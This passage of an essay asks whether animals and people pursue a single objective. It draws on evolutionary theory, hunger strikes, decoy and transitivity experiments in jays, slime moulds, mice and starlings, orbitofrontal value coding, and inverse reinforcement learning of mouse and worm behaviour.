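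Many evolutionary psychologists object that animals don't maximise fitness. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as carrying out adaptations instead. Natural selection can only favour inherited mechanisms that worked well on average in the past, so it can't adjust one animal's behaviour to its situation. The wiki's example is human taste, which still favours calorie-rich food because it evolved when calories were scarce. If our taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

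Many salmon also fail to maximise their fitness when they meet an impassable dam. Some enter other streams, but many die below the dam without spawning, because the changes that prepare a salmon's body for spawning also destroy it, whether or not it has found a mate. A fish that maximised fitness would look for another stream, or slow its decline until it found one.

A chess program also only carries out instructions, yet we learn a lot by saying that it tries to win. The two descriptions are compatible because one is about how the program works and the other is about what its behaviour achieves. Fitness, like survival, can therefore describe an animal in the behavioural sense but not the mechanistic one. When the behaviour stops achieving the goal, as with the dam and the cheeseburger, only the description of the mechanism still predicts what happens. Fitness therefore predicts best where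 conditions resemble those in which the mechanism evolved.

The philosopher Samir Okasha examined this way of thinking in a 2018 book. The University of Bristol's summary of the book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, lists questions such as whether evolved organisms should behave like the agents of rational choice theory and whether maximising fitness corresponds to maximising utility. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of Okasha's main conclusions is that we can properly treat something as an agent pursuing fitness only if it has *unity of purpose*. Its parts must serve a common goal, much as a person's beliefs and desires must be coherent before we can use them to explain what the person does. Organisms usually meet this condition, while groups and genes usually don't.

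However, an organism's parts don't always work together. In house mice, a set of linked genes called the t haplotype passes to most of a male carrier's offspring instead of half, although males with two copies are generally sterile if they survive at all. What helps these genes spread then harms the mouse's other genes, so its parts don't all serve a single goal. According to Okasha, biologists have to show that an organism's parts work together before they can describe it as maximising anything. This usefully restricts the claim that every organism has an objective, because researchers can check whether the parts work together.

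The salmon is a difficult case for any account of an organism's objective in the normative sense. A salmon that spawns and dies has done very well by the standard of fitness but badly by the standard of survival, since it would have lived longer at sea. The enactivist argument from precariousness also seems to imply that the salmon has done badly, because Barandiaran and colleagues derive an organism's norm from what it must do to go on existing. If we find it odd to call spawning a failure for a salmon, then neither its bodily needs nor its self-maintenance can be the whole standard. But fitness isn't obviously the salmon's own standard either, because it explains why there are still salmon, not why anything is good for this one.

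### Hunger strikes and changing values

Hunger strikers know which need they are leaving unmet, so we can't say they have misjudged it. The usual way to extend the single objective to such conduct is to treat a human project as one more variable with a target. Yoshida and Man list *Where does value come from?*, a 2019 paper by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, among the works that define reward as movement towards set points. The drive formula does not require those set points to be bodily. A prisoner could have a set point for political status, and the gap would be between the status the prisoner demands and the status the government allows.

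We can put this into the formula, again with exponents of 4 and 3. Let the political gap be 20 units and the prisoner's energy deficit 10. Eating a meal that provides 2 units of energy would then lower the drive by about 0.65. Suppose refusing the meal has a 5% chance of making the government concede enough to halve the gap. Refusing then lowers the drive by about 1.4 on average, so the prisoner should refuse. If the energy deficit reaches 30, eating lowers the drive by about 7.1 and refusing lowers it by only about 0.3 on average, so the prisoner should eat.

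The extended formula therefore predicts that people will begin hunger strikes and give them up as they starve. Many do, but ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981. A modeller can fit these deaths by raising the political gap from 20 to 60. At an energy deficit of 30, eating the meal is then worth 1.1 and refusing it 6.1, so the formula has the prisoner keep refusing. But if the only evidence for a gap of 60 is that the prisoner died, the formula has been fitted to the death and did not predict it. A stronger test would be for psychologists to measure each prisoner's commitment at the start and use it to predict who would stop and when.

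In an online discussion about future artificial agents, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, participants argued at length about which of these human goals is more typical. One participant denied that a person's behaviour flows from any fixed ranking of outcomes, and pointed to several ways in which goals change. Some people grow up eating meat and stop because they come to care about animals. A believer who loses faith can no longer aim to serve God. Mathematicians devote their lives to a subject they had once never heard of. People sometimes have children because they expect parenthood to give them new values, and they welcome the change. Someone maximising a fixed objective would normally try to prevent that.

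Another participant replied that these examples were about values, and that homeostasis was a more central example of a human goal. It is very hard to talk anyone out of eating or sheltering from the cold. People also work for wages, build houses and write safety rules to protect their bodies in the future, so much of what they do, however varied, may serve a few constant needs. On this view, homeostasis is a person's top-level goal, and nothing else they do can change it.

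A third participant raised martyrs and people who starve themselves to death. If a person's reasons can outweigh hunger, bodily needs are on the same level as other reasons and don't control them. The defender of homeostasis conceded that "no way" had been too strong, but still thought bodily needs were much harder to disturb than most pursuits. Someone else asked how homeostasis could explain why people go on dates or to college, and the defender answered that it was meant to cover only one major class of behaviour.

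After these concessions, the two sides disagree less. Homeostasis predicts what nearly everyone does when they are cold or thirsty, but not reliably what they do once they are comfortable. One participant suggested that people regulate roles as well as bodies, so a person acts to remain a good father or a professor. This suggestion would cover the hunger striker, for whom eating would mean no longer being someone who keeps faith with the other prisoners. It resembles the enactivist account of habits and skills that sustain one another, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has said how to measure whether a role is intact. It also doesn't explain why some people give up a role they could have kept.

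Another answer in the discussion drops the single goal. On this view, a learning system has a spread of possible values. The situation determines which of them guide its behaviour, and the spread shifts as the system meets new situations. Someone whose ordinary values include "don't steal" and "be nice" may find that these don't help in choosing between charities, and so adopt a broader moral theory. The older values then limit how far the new one applies. This is a believable account of how people acquire values without simply discarding the ones they had, but as it stands, it is compatible with any change of mind. To predict one, we would need to know in advance which situations bring out which values, and how strongly the older values limit the new ones.

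A defender of the needs-based objective could also set aside the hunger striker's decision and point to the body's regulating mechanisms. Each has a goal in the sense that a thermostat does, whether or not the person knows or cares about it. A hunger striker's body goes on regulating blood sugar, breaking down fat and then muscle to do so. We could say that staying alive has value for the body even though the person has decided to risk death, as we might for someone with anorexia or a soldier who dies to save others. This is a reasonable description of the physiology, and a good doctor would take it into account. But the needs-based objective then describes only the striker's organs and doesn't cover the refusal to eat.

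If we count the body's goals and the person's together, a hunger striker doesn't have the unity of purpose that Okasha requires. We could still write one objective that weighed these goals against each other, but the strike would be our only evidence for the weights. To decide what is good for the striker, we would also have to judge whether the cause is worth the striker's remaining days of life. We can use physiology to estimate how many days remain, but not to make that judgment.

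## Whether animals weigh their options on one scale

An experimenter can offer a starling the same two foods hundreds of times, but can't repeat a hunger strike to find out how a prisoner weighs food against a cause. If a single objective describes the starling, its choices should fit on one scale while its bodily state stays the same. Defenders of homeostatic reinforcement learning expect the scale to shift with hunger and thirst. Enactivists would expect it to depend also on what the bird has done and learned, even when its bodily state is the same.

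### What one scale predicts

Suppose a bird scores food on a single scale, with a worm at 3, a cherry at 2 and a seed at 1. Its preferences must then be transitive, meaning they can't form a cycle. Adding the seed to the bird's options also shouldn't change how it ranks the worm and the cherry. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which differs from the independence that von Neumann and Morgenstern required of gambles.

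Animals rarely choose the same thing every time, so researchers compare how often they choose each option. If the bird picks each food in proportion to its score, it takes the worm over the cherry 60% of the time. When the seed is also on offer, it takes the worm 50% of the time, the cherry 33% and the seed 17%, so the ratio of worms to cherries is still three to two. Under the *constant-ratio rule*, this ratio stays the same whatever else is on offer. A weaker condition, *regularity*, requires only that adding an option doesn't increase the share of any existing option.

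An animal can break the constant-ratio rule and still score its options on one scale. If a bird is choosing between a cherry and a worm, adding a second cherry will probably take more choices from the first cherry than from the worm, even though the bird's scores haven't changed. A violation of regularity is harder to reconcile with a single scale, because the added option makes the bird choose the worm more often when the worm is no better than before.

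### Jays, slime moulds and mice

Grey jays in Algonquin Park, Ontario, provide one of the clearest apparent failures of transitivity. Twelve semi-tame birds were collecting raisins to store. To get them, a jay had to hop into one of two wire-mesh tubes, and going deeper presumably felt more dangerous. The birds chose between three options, two at a time, with 50 choices for each pair:

- one raisin, 28 cm into the tube
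- two raisins, 42 cm into the tube
- three raisins, 56 cm into the tube

On average, the jays took one raisin over two 71% of the time, and two over three 82% of the time. If they weighed the options on a single scale, they should strongly prefer one raisin to three, but they took the one only 48% of the time. Three birds leaned towards the three raisins, which would complete a cycle, but none of those preferences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The group's choices therefore broke transitivity without clearly forming a cycle. A simple rule such as "go deeper only if there is a lot more food there" could produce this pattern.

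The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no brain but shows a large decoy effect. It is a single giant cell that spreads out in search of food, and bright light damages it. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, used it to ask whether such effects come from the way brains process information. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, one food contained 3% oatmeal and lay in the dark, and another contained 5% oatmeal and lay in bright light. The slime moulds chose each about equally often. When the researchers added a third food, with 1% oatmeal in the dark, few slime moulds chose it, but the share choosing the 5% food fell to about 20% and the share choosing the 3% food rose to about 80%. This rise breaks regularity.

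In a later review, *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, Beekman and Latty (2015) conclude that organisms judge options against one another instead of giving each an absolute value. But the slime mould may not be comparing values at all. Each part of the cell contracts rhythmically, faster near food and slower near light, and veins that carry more fluid grow thicker at the expense of other veins. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* treats such self-reinforcement as the key to how these systems decide. A small early difference in flow can grow into a large difference in where the cell goes, and a third food might be enough to change the outcome. The same paper notes that *Temnothorax* ants can sometimes ignore a decoy when choosing a nest together.

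Shafir, Waite and Smith report in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* that decoys also changed the choices of honeybees and, in a separate experiment, grey jays. Hemingway and colleagues (2021) say that decoys can affect frogs and fish too, but that researchers still have a poor understanding of when such effects occur.

Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, found no violations of economic rationality in 15 female mice that lived in cages with four water dispensers. In one experiment, the dispensers gave drops of different sizes, from 6 to 22 microlitres, or nothing. In another, the drops were the same size but came with different probabilities, from 20% to 80%, or not at all. Across 22 tests of transitivity, only one difference went against transitivity, and it was small enough to be chance.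 Adding a little water to the dispensers that had been empty did not detectably change how the mice chose between the better two.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because the options differed in only one respect at a time. Any mouse that wants more water will rank 22 microlitres above 14 and 14 above 6. The jays and slime moulds had to weigh food against danger, which is a harder test of whether animals use a common scale.

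The mice also didn't simply rank dispensers by average water per visit. At first they were better at telling apart probabilities than volumes, even when the difference in average return was about the same. After several weeks of practice, they could tell volumes apart better than they had earlier told probabilities apart. They may have had one scale all along and needed practice to notice small differences in drop size.

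### The starling decoys

Animals can't be told what their options are, as people can, so they have to learn by trying them. If the options include food, animals trained on one set of options may end up better fed than animals trained on another. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) suspected that this difference explained some decoy effects.

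Their starlings pecked coloured keys for food. Each key gave a certain number of small portions after a certain wait, followed by a 60-second pause. The birds chose mainly between a *large* option and a *quick* one. Depending on the treatment, a third key offered either a *slow decoy* or a *small decoy*.

| Option | Portions | Wait | Portions per second of waiting | Portions per minute, including the 60-second pause |
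|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Earlier work had shown that the amount of food divided by the wait predicts starlings' preferences well. By that measure, the large and quick options are equal and both decoys are worse. But if we also count the pause, the slow decoy provides food about four times as fast as the small one.

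The two explanations of decoy effects predict opposite results here. If a starling compares options feature by feature, the slow decoy should make it choose the large option more often, because that option gives the same amount of food as the decoy but sooner. The small decoy should make it choose the quick option more often, because that option gives more food than the decoy after the same wait. If hunger matters instead, the result depends on how a well-fed bird chooses.

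Schuck-Paim and colleagues first tested the effect of hunger without decoys. Ten starlings chose between the large and quick options while receiving free portions equal to what one decoy or the other would have given them. When the birds received less free food, they preferred the large option more strongly (p < 0.008). So the small decoy, which leaves birds hungrier, should increase their preference for the large option, and the slow decoy should reduce it.

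The researchers then trained twelve other starlings with the decoys themselves. Six ate only what they earned. The researchers gave the other six extra food twice in every block of nine trials, so that total food and total time were the same whichever decoy was present. Every bird spent 20 sessions with each decoy, and the analysis covered the last five.

In the group without extra food, the birds tended to prefer the large option more strongly when they had trained with the small decoy, as hunger predicts and contrary to what feature-by-feature comparison predicts. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). It also widened over a session (p = 0.006), as it should if the birds' intake was gradually diverging. In the group with extra food, neither effect appeared (p = 0.68 and p = 0.32).

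When Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared two-way and three-way choices within the same treatment, so that the birds were equally well fed in both, the decoy's presence made no detectable difference. Comparing choices across treatments could lead a researcher to mistake the effect of hunger for irrationality. In the group without extra food, the quick option's share was higher in three-way choices that included the slow decoy than in two-way choices the same birds made during their training with the small decoy (p = 0.049). This looks like a failure of regularity, but the difference came from what the birds had been eating rather than from the options available.

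With only six birds in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the decoys themselves. Still, the three results are consistent with one another. The birds' preference changed when their intake was changed without decoys, seemed to change when decoys altered their intake, and did not change when decoys left their intake the same.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that a hungrier bird chooses the large option more often because each extra portion is worth less to a bird that already has plenty, so a well-fed bird loses less by picking the poorer option. Suppose a bird's benefit is the square root of its reserves. With reserves of 4, gaining 5 portions instead of 2 is worth √9 − √6, or about 0.55. With reserves of 16, it is worth √21 − √18, or about 0.34. If birds make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose, the hungrier bird will choose the large option more consistently.

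*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* offers evidence for the same conclusion. It tested monkeys' choices between foods when they were sated, partly sated and hungry, and one monkey's choices formed several cycles when she was sated. She chose between each pair of foods only twice, so a couple of careless choices between foods she barely wanted could have produced a cycle.

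### What hunger explains and what it doesn't

Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply their explanation to two earlier findings. In one, grey jays chose between taking one raisin or three from a tube, and the three were riskier to reach. Jays that had previously got only one raisin per visit chose the three more often than jays that had been offered one or three. But the first group had collected only about 25 raisins by then, compared with about 62 for the second, so it had more to gain from taking the risk.

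In the other finding, rufous hummingbirds preferred one artificial flower over another more strongly when the experimenters added a poorer third type as a decoy. The two original flowers yielded 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second, and the decoy yielded 59.5. If the birds spent a fifth of their visits on the decoy and split the rest evenly, their average return would fall from about 87 to about 81 joules per second. They may therefore have been hungrier, and hunger would favour the richer flower. Nobody had measured whether they were hungrier, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues say only that this needs checking before anyone calls the birds irrational.

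Hunger doesn't always push choices in the same direction. Schuck-Paim and colleagues cite studies in which hungrier animals became more impatient, the opposite of what their starlings did. A defender of one scale could therefore use hunger to explain almost any awkward result. The explanation is still worth taking seriously, because an experimenter can test it by equalising the food and seeing whether the effect goes away.

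The reasoning about hoards doesn't seem to account for the twelve jays with the three tubes. From their choices, we can work out that they collected about 65 raisins when the options were one and two, and about 100 when the options were one and three. By that reasoning, the second test should have made them more cautious and led them to take the single raisin near the entrance even more often, but they took it less often.

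Hunger isn't an obvious explanation for the slime moulds' choices either. They weren't fed through weeks of training, and Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports the decoy effect in slime moulds that were all starved. Brief contact with the third food could have affected their condition slightly, but probably not enough to change what 30% of them chose.

The best evidence that something besides hunger matters again comes from starlings. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013) trained birds with four symbols, each of which led to two pellets after a wait. In one context the birds met A, with a 5-second wait, or B, with 10 seconds. In another they met C, with 10 seconds, or D, with 20. To keep the birds equally well fed in both contexts, the researchers lengthened the pause after every five trials by whatever time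 the shorter waits had saved.

B and C were then identical in food and delay, and hunger couldn't have made the birds prefer one over the other. Yet when the seven birds chose between them, they took C 69.7% of the time, and every bird took it more than half the time. During training, C had been the better option in its pair, and B the worse option in its own. The birds pecked at the same rhythm while waiting for either, so they hadn't simply misremembered the delays.

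An objective defined only by food, waiting time and hunger can't produce this preference. A modeller has to add what each symbol was paired with in the past, which is the kind of dependence on history that enactivists emphasise. But this is a small addition, and it doesn't require a new kind of state.

Some starling results are mixed. Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, offered birds a choice between a fixed number of pellets and numbers that varied to different degrees. Overall, their choices satisfied transitivity and regularity, but the third option still changed the birds' relative preference between the other two.

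### Cycles in an animal that maximises survival

A cycle of preferences, even in a perfectly controlled experiment, doesn't necessarily refute a single objective. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) show in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal maximising its fitness can make intransitive choices, because an option it doesn't take now may still be available later as insurance against a run of bad luck.

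An invented example shows how. A bird needs 4 units of food by nightfall and has time for two visits. It hides as soon as it has enough. There are three places to feed:

- The bush gives 4 units half the time and nothing otherwise, and it is safe.
- The hedge always gives 2 units, with a 10% chance on each visit that a hawk kills the bird.
- The field always gives 4 units, with a 15% chance that a hawk kills the bird.

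On any day only two of these places are available, and the bird can switch between them for its second visit. Its chance of surviving depends on where it goes first:

| Places available | Chance of surviving, by first visit | Best first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and field | Bush 92.5%, field 85% | Bush |
| Field and hedge | Field 85%, hedge 81% | Field |
| Hedge and bush | Hedge 81%, bush 75% | Hedge |

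The bird should choose the bush over the field, the field over the hedge, and the hedge over the bush. The bush is a good first choice only if the field is there to fall back on, because if the bush turns out to be empty, one visit to the hedge can't provide enough food.

The cycle appears only because the table ranks first visits. Plans for the whole day can all be ranked on one scale, the chance of surviving. Trying the bush and then, if necessary, the field comes first at 92.5%, followed by the field at 85%, the hedge twice at 81%, and the bush twice at 75%. An experimenter could check this by making the bird stay with whichever place it picks first. The bird should then prefer the field to the hedge, the hedge to the bush, and the field to the bush.

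The same point holds for an animal that only wants to eat as fast as possible. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that if foods may disappear or better ones may soon turn up, the animal's choices can break transitivity, and its choice between two foods can change when a third is available. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains that, for some foods, the best policy is to choose B over A, C over B and A over C.

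Time is part of the reason. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, from the University of Bristol, compares the animal to a property developer who can renovate only one house at a time. House B may be a better buy than house A if no other houses are for sale. But if house C might also come up, the developer may do better to buy A, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate. Similarly, an animal that sees a third food may learn something about what it will find next, even if it never eats that food.

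So the jays may have behaved sensibly. They had 50 visits with each pair of tubes, and each trip to hide raisins took time. But this defence is as flexible as the appeal to hunger, because if a modeller may assume any future that makes a choice look wise, no choice could count against the objective. To defend the jays properly, researchers would have to measure how long the trips took and how dangerous the tubes were, then calculate the best choices without looking at what the jays did.

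### What would count against one scale

A cycle would be strong evidence against a proposed objective if the animal's bodily state was the same each time, its choice was final, and the other options gave it no information about the future. These conditions would rule out the explanations above. The animal would also need to have more than a slight preference in each choice, because otherwise carelessness could produce the cycle.

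Even then, the result would refute only objectives that score outcomes as the experimenter defined them. A defender of a single objective could split "three raisins" into "three raisins when one was available" and "three raisins when two were available", and score them separately. With enough splitting, some objective will fit any behaviour, so the test is again whether a scale estimated in one situation predicts choices in another.

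By this test, Vasconcelos and colleagues' starlings do have something like one scale, although it doesn't measure food per second. When a symbol appeared alone, the birds pecked it sooner if they seemed to value it more. The researchers used these delays to predict choices between two symbols, assuming that each symbol triggers a response after its usual delay and the bird pecks whichever symbol triggers the faster response. In their simulations, the birds chose C over B 70.3% of the time, close to the 69.7% observed. The prediction for A against C was less accurate. The simulated birds chose A about 62% of the time, while the real birds chose it about 80% of the time.

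On this account, the starling never weighs B against C. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the birds took longer to decide when two symbols appeared, and argue that this makes sense for an animal that usually meets its food one item at a time. An observer can rank the options by how quickly the bird responds to each, so an objective could describe the choices in the behavioural sense. It is less clear that one describes them in the mechanistic sense, since on this account the bird does not compare two values.

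### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for such a step in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported the best-known evidence in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006). They offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, we can say that a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. The researchers found neurons whose firing followed these values. Some tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, and others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their firing didn't depend on which side of the screen the juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look.

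A second study by the same pair, published in 2008, found that neurons tracking the value of one juice responded in much the same way whichever other juice was offered. If choices depend on such signals, they should be largely transitive. Padoa-Schioppa then found in 2009 that the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so that the same extra drop changes their firing less when the range is wide. This adjustment could make some choices depend on context, unless the brain corrects for it later.

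Correlations of this kind don't show that the monkey uses the signal. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex. Weak currents made monkeys choose as if a particular offer had become more valuable, and stronger currents made their choices more erratic. The region therefore contributes to these choices.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute the interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021), arguing that an animal can choose well without putting a value on anything. It could learn a policy directly, becoming more likely to repeat actions that turn out well and less likely to repeat those that turn out badly. Or it could follow a rule of thumb, as the jays may have done. An observer could still calculate values from the animal's choices and find neurons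 whose activity matched them, because activity linked to attention or to the strength of a tendency to act would also rise and fall with value.

The stimulation experiment makes it likely that the neurons affect the monkey's choices, but it doesn't show what their activity represents. The monkey would behave as if grape juice were worth more even if the current only strengthened its tendency to take grape juice. If Hayden and Niv's alternative is right and the monkey has learned only what to do when grape and apple appear together, it should have no basis for choosing when grape first appears with cherry, whereas a monkey that stores a value for each juice should choose sensibly at once. The rats that suddenly approached a lever for salt did more than repeat a learned action, so at least some animals must be able to work out what an outcome is worth to them now.

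Juices are also too similar to test whether one scale covers all of an animal's needs. Ethan Richman and colleagues came closer in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023) by letting mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose freely between food and water at equal distances. The mice took food several times in a row, then switched to water for a while, and the timing of the switch was partly random. Activity in neurons across many parts of the brain reflected which of the two the mouse was pursuing. The researchers describe this as a state that drifts about a landscape with a valley for each need, where the food valley becomes shallower as the mouse eats.

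The simplest version of the drive formula predicts that a mouse will alternate between food and water, but the real mice persisted with one. Suppose a mouse is 10 units short of both energy and water, and each serving supplies 2 units. With exponents of 4 and 3, the two servings are worth the same at first. After one serving of food, another is worth about 1.7 and a serving of water about 4.0, so the mouse should switch immediately and keep alternating. A modeller can explain the persistence by adding a penalty for switching, and animals foraging in the wild certainly face one, since food and water are seldom side by side. But persistence could also come directly from the way the brain settles into pursuing one thing, without comparing values at each step.

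### A test across several needs

To separate these views, researchers would have to test choices between rewards that meet different needs while keeping the body's state fixed. Suppose a rat is hungry, thirsty and cold. Before each choice, the experimenter measures its blood sugar, blood concentration and temperature, and corrects any drift with an infusion or by changing the cage's temperature. The rat makes one final choice between two small rewards, and it can't predict from the options what it will be offered next.

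A rat's choices over many trials might show that it is indifferent between 1 gram of food and 2 millilitres of water, and between 2 millilitres of water and 6 minutes of warmth. If it weighs all three on one scale, it should also be indifferent between 1 gram of food and 6 minutes of warmth. If the rat consistently wants 12 minutes of warmth in place of the food, even when mistakes are less likely, the three rewards don't fit on one scale. A single scale also implies that these amounts shouldn't change when the rat is offered an extra option that is clearly worse than the 1 gram of food, such as half a gram.

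The drive formula still needs to be tested, which the experimenter could do by making the rat thirstier and changing nothing else. If the formula is right, exponents fitted to the rat's earlier choices should predict how much more it values water relative to both food and warmth.

A third comparison would use two groups of rats in the same bodily state but with different training, as in the experiment with symbols B and C. If training changes how much warmth a rat will give up for a gram of food, bodily needs alone don't determine the scale. This result would support the enactivist claim that standards depend on history, but it wouldn't rule out a single objective, because each rat could still have consistent preferences.

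Neural recordings from the same animals could test the mechanistic claim. Neurons that carry a common value signal should respond equally to 1 gram of food, 2 millilitres of water and 6 minutes of warmth, which differ physically but for which the rat will give up the same amount. When an infusion makes the rat thirstier, the neurons' response to an offer of water should rise before the rat drinks any.

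## Recovering an animal's rewards from its behaviour

In a choice experiment the researcher sets the options, but a mouse loose in a maze can drink, explore, go home or sit still, and an observer has to work out what it is after. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. If one fixed reward function predicted what a mouse did all night, a single objective would describe the mouse well in the behavioural sense. Several research groups have predicted mouse behaviour better by switching between two or more reward functions than by using one. Whether this counts against a single objective depends on what causes the switches.

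### Working backwards in two rooms

Suppose a mouse lives in two connected rooms, a nest and a room with water. Once a minute it either stays where it is or moves to the other room. Out of 100 choices (the figures are invented), it picks the water room 88 times, at the same rate from either room.

The researcher first lists the states, which are the two rooms, and the actions, which are staying and moving. The next step is to assume how rewards lead to choices. A common assumption is that the animal usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one:

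chance of action a in state s = e^Q(s, a) / (sum of e^Q(s, b) over every available action b)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the animal can expect from now on if it takes action a in state s. Both rooms lead to the same choices a minute later, so the later rewards cancel and only the difference in reward between the two rooms matters. The researcher then tries different values for this difference. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that the mouse will pick the water room 50% of the time. A difference of 1 in favour of the water room gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%, which matches the record. The researcher then checks the result against choices not used in the fitting.

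The method's basic weakness is that infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is why Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) call the problem "generally ill-posed" in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*. The water room and the nest could be worth 2 and 0, or 12 and 10, or 0 and −2. The first pair suggests that the mouse likes the water room and the last that it dislikes the nest, but we could not tell which is right from any record of its choices between the two. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because a more careless mouse would need a larger difference to produce the same 88%.

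Researchers narrow the possible rewards by assuming, for example, that reward depends only on where the animal is, or that similar states have similar rewards. These assumptions also rule out a reward that gives the animal 1 for whatever it does. But the fitted rewards are only as good as the assumptions, and the main test is whether those rewards predict new behaviour.

### Worms on a temperature gradient

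Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the method to *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that steers by temperature. They kept worms at 20°C with plenty of food, then put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, with the middle at 17, 20 or 23°C. They tracked the worms for an hour, and in each case the worms gathered near 20°C.

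Their model assumes that a worm tends to keep moving as it already is, and that changing course has a cost:

chance of next state s′ is proportional to (chance of s′ if the worm just carries on) × e^v(s′)

where v(s′) is the reward, minus the cost of steering, that the worm can expect from s′ onwards. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two descriptions of the worm's state. One contained only the temperature, and the other also contained how fast the temperature was changing. They divided the data into nine parts and predicted each part from the other eight. The fuller description predicted the fed worms' movements better (p = 0.0002).

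On this account, a fed worm prefers to be warming up when it is too cold and cooling down when it is too hot. It also tends to move along lines of constant temperature. One fixed function of two variables therefore describes much of how a fed worm steers, though it doesn't explain the worm's sharp turns.

Worms kept at 20°C without food avoided that temperature, and used only the temperature itself to do so. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted their model to these worms and to the fed worms separately. A defender of a single objective could combine the two fits by making hunger an input, but the starved worms had also never experienced 20°C with food. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that fed worms steer towards 20°C because they have learned to associate it with food. To separate hunger from learning, an experimenter could feed worms at 20°C and then starve them at another temperature. If hunger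 alone reverses the preference, these worms should avoid 20°C too.

### Rewards that change in a labyrinth

Most of the evidence on whether describing mouse behaviour takes more than one reward function comes from a single set of recordings, which Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Two groups of ten mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a branching maze with 127 locations. One group had been deprived of water and could drink at the end of one branch, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had not been deprived, and its maze had no water port.

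In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the rewards drift over time. They described the reward at each location as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps:

reward at location s at time t = w₁(t) × map₁(s) + w₂(t) × map₂(s) + …

The maps stay the same during a trip into the maze, while their weights change a little each second. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 and tested it on the other 40. Two maps were enough, one with a high reward at the water port and the other with a high reward at the entrance, which led to the home cage. The model predicted the 40 test trips much better than two models with a fixed reward did, although the paper shows the gain only in a graph.

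Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the weight on the water map fell as the mice became sated and tired. But the entrance became more rewarding than the port after only about six seconds, and each mouse made over a hundred trips in a night. A mouse is unlikely to tire in six seconds and recover in time for the next trip. A simpler explanation is that a mouse has to wait up to 90 seconds after one drink for another, so it may as well leave the port even if it is still thirsty.

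Zhu and colleagues modelled the same trips with sudden switches instead of gradual drift. In their model, a mouse has one of a few *intentions* at any moment, each with its own reward function, and switches between them with fixed probabilities. For the thirsty mice, a model with two intentions gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. They called one intention "thirsty" because it led straight to the water. They called the other "tired" because it led back to the entrance and kept the mouse there, although nobody measured whether the mice were tired. The thirsty intention dominated at the start of a trip and the tired one later.

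Their model predicted the mice's behaviour better than the drifting one, and they conclude that animals probably switch suddenly between goals. That conclusion is less certain than the improvement in prediction. In a simulated maze, their method had already beaten the earlier one when both used a single reward, so part of its advantage comes from how it estimates rewards. They also ran each fit on the mouse data ten times and kept the run that did best on the test data, so the reported score is better than it would be on new mice.

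### Adding memory

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, used much longer stretches of behaviour from the ten thirsty mice, in 238 sequences of 500 steps. They let the reward depend on the mouse's present and previous locations, and let the chance of switching between reward functions depend on where the mouse was. The best of their main models had three reward functions, which they called water, home and explore. It predicted held-out behaviour better than switching models that lacked one or both of these dependencies, and better than a model with a single reward function.

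However, the single reward function in this comparison depended only on the mouse's current location and action, so we can't tell how much of its disadvantage came from being a single function and how much from having no memory. In the explore mode, a mouse at the port got a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which Ke and colleagues point out makes sense given the 90-second wait. A single reward function that included the time since the last drink could produce the same behaviour.

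*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for finding single rewards of this kind. The method infers *reward machines*, which keep track of what has happened and change the reward accordingly. For the labyrinth, a small machine might have two conditions, "water available" and "water used up". Drinking would move it from the first to the second, and it would move back after 90 seconds. An observer who left out the machine's condition would see two alternating reward functions.

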